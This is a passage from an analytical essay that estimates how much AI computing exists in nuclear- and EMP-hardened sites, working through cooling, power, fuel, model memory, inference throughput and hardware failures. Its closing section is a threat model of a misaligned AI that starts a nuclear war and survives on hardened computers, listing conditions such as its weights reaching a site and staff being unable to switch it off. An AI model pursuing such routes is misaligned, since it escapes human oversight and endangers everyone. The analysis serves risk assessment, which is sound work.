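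These counts assume air in the cells. With water in them, the limit is about 1.3 cm, and the 100-megawatt hall would need about 6,000 cells each way. Such narrow tubes clog easily and need more pumping. The closed metal circuit described earlier looks more practical because its metre-wide pipes could stay undivided. A gigawatt would need about ten pairs of these pipes, or 20 in total, slightly more than the standard's design aim of fewer than 20 per building. Letting the water warm by 20°C would halve the number.

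The pipes only move the heat to the surface, where coolers have to pass it to the air. Air holds so little heat that 100 megawatts would warm about 8,500 cubic metres of it by 10°C every second. At 3 metres a second, that much air needs an opening of 2,800 square metres, and a gigawatt would need one ten times as large. Blast valves can't sensibly cover openings of this size, so the coolers have to stand outside. Evaporative coolers need less air, but at a 100-megawatt site in the desert they would use about 3,600 tonnes of water a day.

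The alternative is to store the heat underground for as long as the attack lasts. Thirty days of cooling at 2.4 cubic metres a second would take 6.2 million cubic metres of water, or about 2,500 Olympic swimming pools. Cheyenne Mountain's original industrial reservoirs would last less than two hours at that rate. Storing the heat in the rock is hardly more practical. At 12 watts per square metre, the rate estimated for the Intacture mine in Italy, the hall would need about 8 square kilometres of tunnel wall.

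Supplying power presents the same difficulty. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE now demands. Power stations on that scale need air or sunlight, and their transmission lines run across open country. The shielded enclosure in Texas described earlier has filters for 6.5 megawatts, so a shielded 100-megawatt hall would need about 15 such sets of filters, and a gigawatt would need more than 150. Diesel could temporarily replace the outside supply, but generating a gigawatt for 30 days would take 180 million litres, more than half the cargo of a large supertanker.

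An attacker could therefore stop a buried data centre by hitting the coolers and transformers above it, which drones can do cheaply. The accelerators would survive, and in a conventional war the owner could restart the site with spare parts, but in a nuclear war there might be nobody to deliver them. Sheltered backup equipment could keep the site running at only a fraction of its normal power, so the owner would have to choose which servers to keep on.

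### Smaller modules and a gigawatt design

Two American companies, Traysar and Armada, plan to bury much smaller data centres for the US military. Traysar has presented Terminus, a truck-mounted drilling rig, and Armada makes transportable modular data centres, which the US Navy has used in exercises. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) reports that the companies plan to place modules underground near the forces that use them and link several sites so that important work never depends on a single one. The companies say a buried module could keep working after surface infrastructure failed. They describe the partnership as exploratory, and the announcement includes no test results.

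Armada's largest module, Orion, uses 10 megawatts, and the next largest, Leviathan, uses 1.77. The numbers are much easier at this size:

| Module | Power | Cooling water, warmed by 10°C | Cells of 11.7 cm each way | Diesel for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leviathan | 1.77 MW | 42 litres a second | 2 | 320,000 litres |
| Orion | 10 MW | 240 litres a second | 8 | 1.8 million litres |

Around ten road tankers could bring a month's fuel for a Leviathan. A Leviathan could run the equivalent of about 1,000 Nvidia H100s, and an Orion about 5,600, at the ratio of power to chips that Epoch AI estimates for the Inner Mongolian campus. The module would still need a cooler at the surface or a large store of water, and its generators would need air. A small cooler is easier to hide, duplicate or put behind a wall than the coolers of a gigawatt campus, so the claim that a module could outlast the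 surface infrastructure is at least plausible for a conventional attack. Whether it could survive an EMP depends on shielding that the companies have not described.

The Renaissance System, a company founded in 2026, has a far more ambitious design for up to 1,000 megawatts of computing under 30 acres (12 hectares), which would use no grid electricity or municipal water. According to Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, the company claims protection against drones and EMP, but its figures are design targets that nobody has verified in the field.

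The EMP claims are hard to reconcile. The company promises "level 3" protection and says the design exceeds military standards by a factor of three to ten. If level 3 refers to the civilian guidelines, it means at least 30 dB of shielding, while the military standard requires 80 dB. Beating that standard by a factor of three to ten in field strength would mean 90 to 100 dB. The two claims may refer to different measurements, and a buyer would need to know what each one measures.

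Heat and power raise bigger doubts. A gigawatt from 30 acres is about 8 kilowatts per square metre, eight times the strength of full sunlight, and all of it has to be removed as heat. Solar panels to supply that much power around the clock would cover more than 20 square kilometres, over 150 times the site's area. The company also criticises fuel cells for tying communities to gas pipelines, so it is unclear where the electricity would come from. It hopes to sign its first commercial agreements in Virginia in early 2027, if it can find investors and get permits.

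## How much hardened computing exists

No public census of hardened computing exists, so any total must be added up from estimates for individual sites. The table compares the cases so far. "Tested" means a company or agency reports a test result, "designed" means engineers built in protection against the effect but no test result is public, and "claimed" means the only evidence is the operator's statement. "Rock" means cover that gives some protection but has no published rating.

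| Case | Blast | Radiation | EMP | Power | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI campus in Inner Mongolia | none known | none known | none known | 221 MW | about 123,000 H100 equivalents |
| Shielded enclosure, Cedar Park, Texas | none known | none known | tested | 6.5 MW (filters) | not public |
| Shielded room at Boyers | rock | rock | tested | 0.2 MW | an insurer's servers |
| Iron Mountain, Boyers | rock | rock | claimed | 15.5 MW | commercial servers |
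| Cheyenne Mountain | designed | designed | claimed | 10.5 MW | missile-warning computers |
| Pionen, Stockholm | designed, later altered | rock | none known | about 1.1 MW | commercial servers |
| Lefdal, Norway | rock | rock | none known | 80 MW | servers and 304 known accelerators |
| Intacture, Italy | rock | rock | claimed | 6 MW | servers and a small AI cluster |
| RAD5545 circuit board | not rated | tested | none known | 35 W | hardened processor |
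| UAE campus | planned, against drones and missiles | some, if buried | none announced | 5,000 MW planned | accelerators |

The facilities with the best evidence of hardening have few accelerators or none. Armed forces built their bunkers for command and warning, which need reliable computers but not many megawatts. AI companies need hundreds of megawatts, but their facilities have little hardening because the companies have so far had little reason to pay for protection against nuclear war. Lefdal, with rock cover and 80 megawatts, comes closest to combining hardening with large-scale computing.

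### An upper limit for Cheyenne Mountain

Even where the equipment is secret, the electricity supply limits how many accelerators a site can run. If the site has power P and each accelerator needs p, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the limit is

N = P / p.

Epoch AI counts accelerators in H100 equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the equipment around it roughly doubles that, so 1.4 kilowatts is a reasonable value for p. Real fleets fall above and below this value. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* lists OpenAI at 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, while the figure for the Inner Mongolian campus is 1.8 kilowatts. Power per H100 equivalent falls as chips improve, and OpenAI's was about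 1.9 kilowatts at the end of 2023.

Cheyenne Mountain's six generators supply 10.5 megawatts, enough for at most 7,500 accelerators at 1.4 kilowatts each. The two real fleets' figures for power per accelerator put the ceiling between 5,800 and 9,400.

The facility has enough floor space for 7,500 accelerators. Packed 32 to a rack, they would need only about 600 square metres, including aisles, and the builders excavated about five acres (20,000 square metres). But powering them would take the full output of all six generators, leaving nothing for lights, ventilation or missile warning. Operators normally keep some generators in reserve, and four generators could power at most 5,000 accelerators.

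The existing missions already share limited power. According to the U.S. Space Force's *October is Air Force Energy Action Month*, technicians shed non-critical loads when the mountain switches from city power to diesel.

Cooling sets a much lower limit if the mountain is sealed. The web page *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* lists the heat-sink reservoir at 4.5 million gallons (17,000 cubic metres), slightly more than the older figure. Warming that water by 20°C over 30 days would absorb about 0.55 megawatts, and the mountain's spring could carry away another 0.5 megawatts. Together they could cool about 750 accelerators at 1.4 kilowatts each, and fewer once heat from the diesel engines and staff is included.

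The number installed today is probably lower still, since the known contracts are for warning systems. It may not be zero, because Roughton names the Defense Intelligence Agency among the mountain's tenants, and an intelligence agency could use accelerators for tasks such as sorting satellite images.

### Strategic Command's headquarters

US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, has a newer building at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Its construction is unusually well documented because it went over budget and Congress ordered an audit. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Strategic Command Facility Construction Project* (2018) puts the construction cost at $617.1 million. VICE's *The US military has a new facility for overseeing nuclear war* gives $1.3 billion, which presumably includes the computers and communications equipment.

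In December 2010 a water main burst next to the command's old headquarters, which dated from 1957, flooding key server rooms and cutting power throughout the building. The first plans for a replacement placed most of it above ground. After the Defense Threat Reduction Agency assessed the design, the command decided to put two whole levels underground.

*USSTRATCOM's new home nears completion* (Hignight, 2018) quotes an Army engineer who described the EMP protection as a three-storey building in a steel box inside a foundation. The box covers only part of the headquarters, which has about 912,000 square feet (85,000 square metres) of floor. It is unclear whether the two secure data centres are inside the shield. *USSTRATCOM Command and Control Facility*, a page by the building's designer, HDR, lists them separately from the shielded operations centre, which HDR elsewhere calls a building within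 a building. *USSTRATCOM Replacement Facility*, a page by the builder, Kiewit, mentions HEMP protection and data centre space but does not specify how much of that space is protected.

Engineers inspected at least some of the protection. In May 2016, the filters meant to keep out electromagnetic pulse failed inspection at a high rate, and the Army asked the contractor for a plan to fix them. The final test results are not public.

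The evidence on blast is weaker. HDR says the structure can withstand winds of 140 mph (63 metres a second). The pressure of such a wind is

q = ½ρv² = ½ × 1.2 × 63² ≈ 2,400 pascals,

or 0.35 psi, about a sixth of the 2 psi that a 1-megaton explosion produces 8 miles away. The underground levels are surely stronger than that, but they have no published overpressure rating. VICE's judgement is that the headquarters is unlikely to survive very long in a full-scale nuclear war. If it escaped a direct attack, HDR expects the operations centre to keep working for up to two weeks after the destruction of its support facilities.

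The power supply is not public either. The old operations centre had 14,000 square feet (1,300 square metres) on two levels. If the new one has that much computer floor and draws 150 watts per square foot, which was fairly typical for data centres in the 2010s, it uses 2.1 megawatts, enough for 1,500 accelerators. The designers removed two cooling towers and two diesel generators to save money, so there may be little capacity for more. *2026 SAME Missouri River JETS 55th CES* (Chesley, 2026) lists an energy plant for Strategic Command and a Nuclear Readiness Operations Center among the projects planned at Offutt for 2028 to 2032. Either could add hardened computing, though the plant may only make the existing supply more reliable.

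No public budget document appears to describe an EMP-protected hall of accelerators. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because construction budgets cover walls, filters and generators, while the armed forces buy computers through other contracts, some of them secret.

### Launch centres, aircraft and shelters

The United States controls its land-based missiles from 45 underground launch centres, built to survive nearby nuclear explosions. The launch centres and silos have their own diesel generators. The U.S. Air Force's *Power production provides generator support to two AFGSC missile fields* describes a project to replace 330 of these generators, which matches the total for two fields with 150 silos and 15 launch centres each. A launch centre has a crew of two and a small amount of equipment. Even at 20 kilowatts of electronics each, all 45 would use 0.9 megawatts.

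Airborne command posts survive by taking off before the missiles arrive. The Society of American Military Engineers (2023) describes a new campus at Offutt with offices for the National Airborne Operations Center and living quarters for the crews on alert. The center's four E-4B aircraft are converted Boeing 747s protected against EMP. Each can generate roughly 1.2 megawatts, much of which the aircraft itself uses, and can stay airborne for days at most. The Navy's 16 E-6B aircraft, which relay orders to missile submarines, are smaller.

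Shielded shelters are harder to count because many organisations can buy them. Armag sells modular buildings shielded to the military standard for nuclear command systems, data centres and generators, and CACI's *EMP Protection* advertises shielded shelters, cabinets and racks. Neither gives sales figures. The only sizeable group with a public number is FEMA's 154 shelters at radio stations. A buyer could put accelerators in the same kind of shelter.

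The military standard suggests that the armed forces have more shielded computer rooms than these. Its scope, summarised in *MIL-STD-188-125-1, High-Altitude EMP Protection for Fixed Ground-Based Facilities*, includes data processing centres as well as radio stations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, a military department or a major command designates which transportable systems must comply fully, according to Baker's summary in *MIL-STD-188-125-2, High-Altitude EMP Protection for Transportable Systems*. The list of designated systems is not public.

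### China and Russia

The power supplies and computers of the Russian sites in the Urals and the Chinese command centres near Beijing are unknown. Figures for chip ownership give only a loose upper limit on their computing. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Everyone else, including every Chinese company and every government, owned the other 29%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, which makes the 29% share about 4.4 million.

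A secret 100-megawatt hall would hold about 71,000 accelerators, or 1.6% of those 4.4 million. An estimate based on company accounts and press reports could easily miss it. The heat would be harder to hide, because the hall would need large coolers at the surface, which satellites can see. But a government could place the coolers beside a power station or factory, where they would attract little attention.

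### Low, middle and high totals

The next table estimates how much power hardened sites have for computing. Most entries are guesses, and the last column gives the reasoning so that readers can substitute their own numbers.

| Group | Low (MW) | Middle (MW) | High (MW) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne Mountain | 1 | 5 | 10.5 | cooling when sealed; half the generators; all the generators |
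| Strategic Command headquarters | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | a quarter, one and three times the old centre's floor area |
| Raven Rock and other US bunkers | 1 | 5 | 21 | one site like Cheyenne Mountain; two in the high case |
| Launch centres and aircraft | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10, 20 or 50 kW per launch centre, plus the aircraft |
| Shielded shelters and small military sites | 2 | 20 | 100 | 200, 1,000 or 5,000 units at 10 to 20 kW |
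| China, Russia and other countries | 5.5 | 34 | 289 | the same as the US military; twice as much in the high case |
| Shielded commercial halls | 0.2 | 50 | 325 | the room at Boyers; ABB's 50 sites at 1 or 6.5 MW |
| **Total** | **11** | **118** | **759** | |

The table counts sites hardened against at least one of the three effects, which for most of the power is EMP. In the middle case, only the bunkers and launch centres have serious protection against nearby blast. If other countries have the same mix as the United States, these sites account for about 22 megawatts, a fifth of the total.

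Only some of this power goes to accelerators. We assume a share of 1% in the low case, 5% in the middle case and 20% in the high case. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), an Epoch AI article, gives the world's total as around 20 million H100 equivalents as of May 2026.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators installed now | 80 | 4,200 | 108,000 |
| Share of the world's AI computing | 0.0004% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
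| Accelerators if they took all the power | 8,000 | 84,000 | 540,000 |
| Share of the world's AI computing | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.7% |

The high case is unlikely because it requires every assumption to be generous. The low case is probably too low, since it leaves out nearly all commercial shielding. A few thousand accelerators is a reasonable best guess, but the true number could easily be ten times larger or smaller.

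The percentages are already out of date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the 20 million in May would have become about 38 million by early December, roughly halving each share. Epoch AI similarly estimates that the stock tripled in 2025.

Including commercial sites protected only by rock would add about 120 megawatts, most of it at Lefdal, and double the power in the middle case. Only 400 or 500 accelerators are publicly documented at these sites, nearly all of them in the Olivia supercomputer and Intacture's AI cluster.

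The biggest unknown is whether any government has a large secret hall of accelerators. One 100-megawatt hall would hold 17 times as many accelerators as the middle estimate of the total. Whether Cheyenne Mountain has none or 750 makes little difference by comparison.

Ordinary accelerators could also outnumber hardened ones after a war. If 1% of the 20 million survived somewhere with electricity and cooling, that would be 200,000, nearly 50 times the middle estimate of hardened accelerators. Hardening makes it easier to predict which machines will survive, but most surviving accelerators might be in unprotected buildings far from any target.

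### How fast the total could grow

Burying and shielding one of Armada's 10-megawatt modules could more than double the world's hardened accelerators, because a module could run between 5,600 and 7,100 H100 equivalents and the middle estimate of the current total is 4,200. ServerNews reports that Armada raised $230 million in May to make more modules, and that Microsoft hinted in April at building protected data centres because of the war in the Middle East.

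If the UAE buried a tenth of its planned 5 gigawatts of data centers, the buried halls could hold about 360,000 accelerators. The halls would count as hardened against EMP only if the builders added shields and filters. The Renaissance design, if built to its full 1 gigawatt, would hold about 710,000 accelerators.

The US Army is also offering land for AI data centres at nine bases. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a developer would have to be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid failed. That condition concerns the base's electricity and does not require the accelerators to survive a pulse. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* reports that the companies pay for construction and operation. They are therefore unlikely to add expensive shielding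 unless the Army demands it. But a guarded site with its own power plant would be a convenient place to add a shielded hall later.

Construction time limits how quickly hardened computing capacity could grow. Strategic Command's headquarters took almost six years to get from the construction contract to near completion, more than two years longer than planned. Factory-built modules could be ready much sooner, and a government that already owned a suitable tunnel could move racks into it within months if it had enough power and cooling. The world's AI computing capacity is now doubling every seven months, so hardened capacity would have to grow at the same rate to keep its share.

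## What hardened computers could run

Hardened sites probably contain a few thousand accelerators, a tiny share of the world's AI computing. These could still run many copies of a capable model, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. One server less than half a metre high and weighing 168 kg can run the best model whose weights anyone can download.

### How much memory a model needs

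To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in fast memory. The memory required, in bytes, is

M = n b / 8,

where n is the number of parameters (each parameter is one stored weight) and b is the number of bits that store each one. A model with a trillion parameters takes 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Developers get down to 4 bits by rounding the weights, which costs little accuracy if they train the model to tolerate it.

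The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026. Mistral says the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, which take up 525 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on one's own hardware, recommends 630 gigabytes in total. The extra is working memory, mostly for data the model stores about the text it has processed so far.

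Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger. The company's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files for Kimi K3, the model K3.1 Pro builds on, take up 1,560 gigabytes. The difference is probably due to some weights being stored at higher precision.

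Both models fit in a DGX B300, a server with eight accelerators. NVIDIA lists its power draw as 14.5 kilowatts and its accelerator memory as 2.3 terabytes, although a datasheet from NVIDIA (2025) lists 2.1 terabytes. With 2.1 terabytes, Kimi K3.1 Pro would leave about 540 gigabytes for working memory.

Coarser rounding lets models run on older or smaller machines. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* fits Kimi K3 on a server with eight H200s, the previous generation of chip. Unsloth has shrunk Large 4 to 223 gigabytes, small enough for a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory. It reports that this version retains 91% of the full model's accuracy at picking the next piece of text. The lost 9% could matter a lot in a long task, where one mistake leads to another.

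The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their models' sizes, so these models may be larger than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even a model ten times its size would take 14 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which would fit in one rack of 72 accelerators with 20 terabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA's figure for the rack.

### Speed for one user

A model writes one token at a time, a token being about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the accelerators have to read the relevant weights from memory, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The speed for one user is therefore at most

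s = B / R,

where B is the memory bandwidth and R is the number of bytes of weights read per token.

R is much smaller than the whole model, because both models are divided into blocks called experts and use only a few for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a design that picks 16 of 896 experts, so 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters are active. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. At 4 bits, R is 52 gigabytes for Kimi and 24.5 gigabytes for Large 4. With the DGX B300's bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second, the limits are about 1,200 tokens a second for Kimi and 2,600 for Large 4.

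Real speeds are lower. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* cites a test in which a lone user of Kimi K3 on B300 accelerators got 220 tokens a second, a little under a fifth of the limit. The accelerators have to exchange results at each of the model's 93 layers and reread stored data about the earlier text. Some software recovers part of this time by predicting several tokens ahead and checking them together. At 220 tokens, or about 165 words, a second, the model still produces text far faster than anyone reads.

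The desktop version of Large 4 would be slower but still usable. Its weights average 1.7 bits, so R is about 10 gigabytes, and a computer with a bandwidth of 800 gigabytes a second could write at most 77 tokens a second.

### The same model on radiation-hardened processors

The RAD5545 board has 4 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold either model, and a bandwidth of 12.75 gigabytes a second. Storing the weights of Large 4 would take 132 boards, which would draw 4.6 kilowatts.

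If the boards worked one after another, each passing its result to the next, reading the weights for one token would take

24.5 / 12.75 = 1.9 seconds.

The arithmetic would take longer still. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 98 billion. A RAD5545 does 3.7 billion floating-point operations a second, so each token would take 26 seconds and a 500-token answer would take 3.7 hours. Models that reason before they answer would take even longer, because they often write thousands of tokens first.

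Dividing every step evenly among all 132 boards would, in theory, give about 5 tokens a second. In practice, the boards would spend most of their time exchanging partial results, which they would have to do several times in every layer. A fully hardened RAD750 would need about four minutes of arithmetic per token, and holding the weights would take about 4,100 of its 128-megabyte boards. NASA's new HPSC chip could do the arithmetic for two tokens a second if it had enough fast memory. A hardened processor could run a very small model, but nothing close to the best ones.

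### Copies per rack and per megawatt

A server running a model for one user leaves most of its capacity unused. Once the accelerators have read a block of weights, they can use it for many conversations with almost no extra reading. A copy here means one such conversation or task. Copies on the same server share one set of weights, but each needs its own working memory.

*Running Kimi K2.6 on B300*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 3,504 tokens a second per accelerator for a trillion-parameter model when each user gets 50 tokens a second. That count includes the text the model reads. The test used 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, so the model writes about a ninth of the total, or 389 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second each, that is enough for nearly 8 copies per accelerator and 62 per server.

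Long coding tasks are more demanding because each copy has to keep track of much more text. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, GB300 accelerators ran about 48 coding sessions at once, at 107 tokens a second each. That is less than one session per accelerator if the test used a whole rack of 72, but a full rack could run more sessions if the test used only part of one.

Batch work, where nobody is waiting for a quick answer, is at the other extreme. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* reports 673,936 tokens a second from one GB300 rack in April 2026. The model was DeepSeek-R1, which dates from January 2025 and is smaller than Large 4. NVIDIA has since reached 1,183,327 tokens a second on a rack of its newer Vera Rubin accelerators.

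SemiAnalysis's figures imply a power draw of about 2.1 kilowatts per GB300, so a megawatt runs about 470 of them. They also imply 1.4 kilowatts for an H200, the value used earlier for an H100. The table uses these figures to scale up the three measurements.

| | One rack (150 kW) | 1 MW | 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 470 | 4,700 |
| Chat, trillion-parameter model: copies at 50 tokens a second | 560 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
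| Chat: tokens written per day | 2.4 billion | 16 billion | 160 billion |
| Coding, Kimi K3: copies at 107 tokens a second | 48 | 310 | 3,100 |
| Coding: tokens written per day | 0.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 29 billion |
| Batch work, DeepSeek-R1: tokens written per day | 58 billion | 380 billion | 3.8 trillion |

The chat figures probably apply roughly to Large 4, although it may run somewhat slower than the model tested. One copy generating 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce 4.3 million tokens a day, or about 3 million words.

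An owner short of hardware can run more copies of a model by running each one more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports 1,247 tokens a second per accelerator when each user gets 150 tokens a second, and 6,234 when each user gets 30. At the slower speed, total output is five times higher and each copy needs a fifth as much of it, so the same machine can run about 25 times as many copies.

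The age of the hardware matters even more. At 107 tokens a second per user, a GB300 handled 169 times as many tokens of Kimi K3 as an H200. Much of that gap arose because the 4-bit model does not fit in one server with eight H200s, and a smaller model would narrow it. Setup also matters. When the cloud company Lambda ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200 accelerators with 32 requests at once, each request got only about 10 tokens a second.

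Under the middle estimate, hardened facilities worldwide could supply about 6 megawatts to accelerators. With the newest hardware, that would run about 22,000 chat copies or 1,900 coding copies. The installed machines are probably older, so the real numbers are likely well below that. Cheyenne Mountain, which can cool about 1 megawatt when sealed, could run a few hundred to a few thousand copies if someone installed new accelerators there.

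### How capable the downloadable models are

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

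Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. This suggests that public scores somewhat overstate the open models' abilities. Raschka points out that companies may also have stronger models that they have not released.

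The evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro is similarly mixed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a hard test of command-line work, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that it came first among open models but 13th overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real user sessions. This ranking is probably the better guide to everyday work.

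A gap of three to ten months makes little difference to the nuclear war scenario. Anyone with a working server after the war could have a model about as good as the best one publicly available earlier in 2026. A misaligned AI would presumably want to run its own weights, which would be at least as easy to store as Kimi's if they were a similar size.

### Training takes far more

Training needs about six operations per active parameter for each token of text, compared with two for running the model, but the amount of text makes a bigger difference. Training Large 4 on 20 trillion tokens would take as much arithmetic as running it on 60 trillion. One copy writing 50 tokens a second would need 38,000 years to write 60 trillion tokens.

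Developers finish training in months by using very large clusters. In 2025 xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 accelerators. At 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, a cluster that size draws about 280 megawatts, more than twice the middle estimate for all the computing in the world's hardened sites. More recent training runs are probably larger. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro on one server takes about 17 kilowatts including cooling, less than a ten-thousandth of the power for the Grok 4 cluster.

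Some good models can be trained on a smaller cluster. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell accelerators. These would draw about 8.4 megawatts, less than the output of Cheyenne Mountain's generators. However, they equal about 9,000 H100s, twice the middle estimate for all hardened sites combined. Two months of training would also burn 3 million litres of diesel, and the mountain's tanks hold only 1.9 million, enough for 38 days.

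Improving an existing model is easier. Mistral says it raised Large 4's score on the same command-line test from 28% to 41% with three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The company has far more hardware than a bunker is likely to hold, but small adjustments to a model can take only a few servers. A hardened site could therefore probably keep adapting its existing model but not train a successor from scratch.

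### Failures and spare parts

The best-known public figures on accelerator failures come from Meta, which in 2024 described 54 days of training its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of the stops to faulty accelerators and 72 to their memory. The annual rate per accelerator is

(148 + 72) / (16,384 × 54/365) = 9%.

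This may overstate permanent failures, because a restart fixes some faults. But the rate comes from a well-run data centre with clean air and steady power, and accelerators that had been through a pulse or a shock might fail sooner.

These failures disrupt training more than inference. All the accelerators in a training run work in step, so one fault stops the whole run until the operators restart it from a checkpoint. At Meta's rate, a run on 4,000 accelerators would stop about twice a day. In inference, a fault interrupts only the copies of the model on one server.

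For a hardened site running inference, failures would hardly matter at first. A one-megawatt hall with 470 accelerators would lose three or four in a month. At a constant rate and with no replacements, the number still working after t years is

N = 470 e^(−0.09t),

or about 300 after five years. Technicians could take parts from broken servers to repair others. If fallout kept people out, the owner could rely on spare servers already installed and switched off.

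A site with a single server has less margin. The chance that all eight accelerators last a year is about 48%. Six would have just enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The chance that at least six still work after three years is about 70%. Large 4 would fit on three. Power supplies, pumps and network parts also fail, so a careful owner would store those as well.

### Fuel

Fuel would usually run out long before the accelerators failed. This table shows how long a diesel store the size of Cheyenne Mountain's would last, assuming 4 kilowatt-hours per litre.

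| Load | Diesel per day | Time on 1.9 million litres |
|---|---|---|
| One server, 17 kW | 100 litres | about 50 years |
| One rack, 150 kW | 900 litres | nearly 6 years |
| 1 MW | 6,000 litres | 10 months |
| 10 MW | 60,000 litres | 32 days |

The longest times are theoretical, because diesel deteriorates in storage, often within a year or two if untreated. The generator also has to match the load, since a large diesel engine runs badly at a few percent of its rated output.

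Many commercial data centres store only enough fuel for a day or two, but they could make it last longer by switching off most of their servers. A 100-megawatt site uses 1.2 million litres of diesel in 48 hours. At 1 megawatt, the same fuel would last 200 days, and the site could still run thousands of copies of a chat model. The operators would need generators that survived and a way to cool one hall without starting the whole cooling plant.

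A single server might not need diesel. Solar panels produce about a fifth of their peak output on average, so supplying 17 kilowatts would take batteries for the night and about 85 kilowatts of panels, which would cover some 425 square metres. The owner could store the panels inside the shelter and set them up after the attack, although smoke from burning cities could dim the sunlight for months or years.

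## Whether a misaligned AI could gain the use of hardened computers

One modern server can run a capable model, so a misaligned AI that started a nuclear war would not need many hardened machines. It would need at least one site where all of these conditions hold:

1. Suitable chips are in place.
2. The AI's weights can get there.
3. The computers keep running through the attack.
4. People or machines maintain them.
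5. The people on site cannot switch the AI off, or do not.

If each condition had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that a given site was usable would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But the AI could try many sites. With n independent sites, each usable with probability p, the chance that at least one is usable is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 50 independent sites has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. These inputs are only illustrative, and real sites are not independent. For example, if no robot can replace a broken pump, every unstaffed site fails for the same reason. If the sites shared all their weaknesses, the chance would stay at 3% however many there were.

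Some hardened sites probably already have the chips a misaligned AI would need, since such sites may hold a few thousand accelerators worldwide. It is less clear how the AI would come to run on them. Armed forces could install it, it could break in, people could help it, or it could rent or build a site before the war.

### Commercial models on classified networks

The US armed forces already run commercial AI models on classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of 1 May 2026 from the War Department (a secondary name for the Department of Defense), announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies will deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers secret information, and people generally use Level 7 for anything more sensitive.

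In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) writes that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies'. Anthropic had wanted contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon had insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes". Everything on Maven, the Palantir system that military staff use for intelligence and operations, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

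GenAI.mil is a separate platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon added an OpenAI product to it on 31 August after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). More than 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months, but that figure does not measure how widely the armed forces use AI on classified systems.

It is unclear whether any of these models run inside a hardened site, because the press release names networks and companies but no buildings. Even if a network reaches a bunker, a terminal there could be using a model that runs on accelerators in an ordinary data centre hundreds of miles away. If the war destroyed the data centre or cut the cable, the terminal would lose access to the model. The AI would survive only if the accelerators and a copy of the weights were inside the shield.

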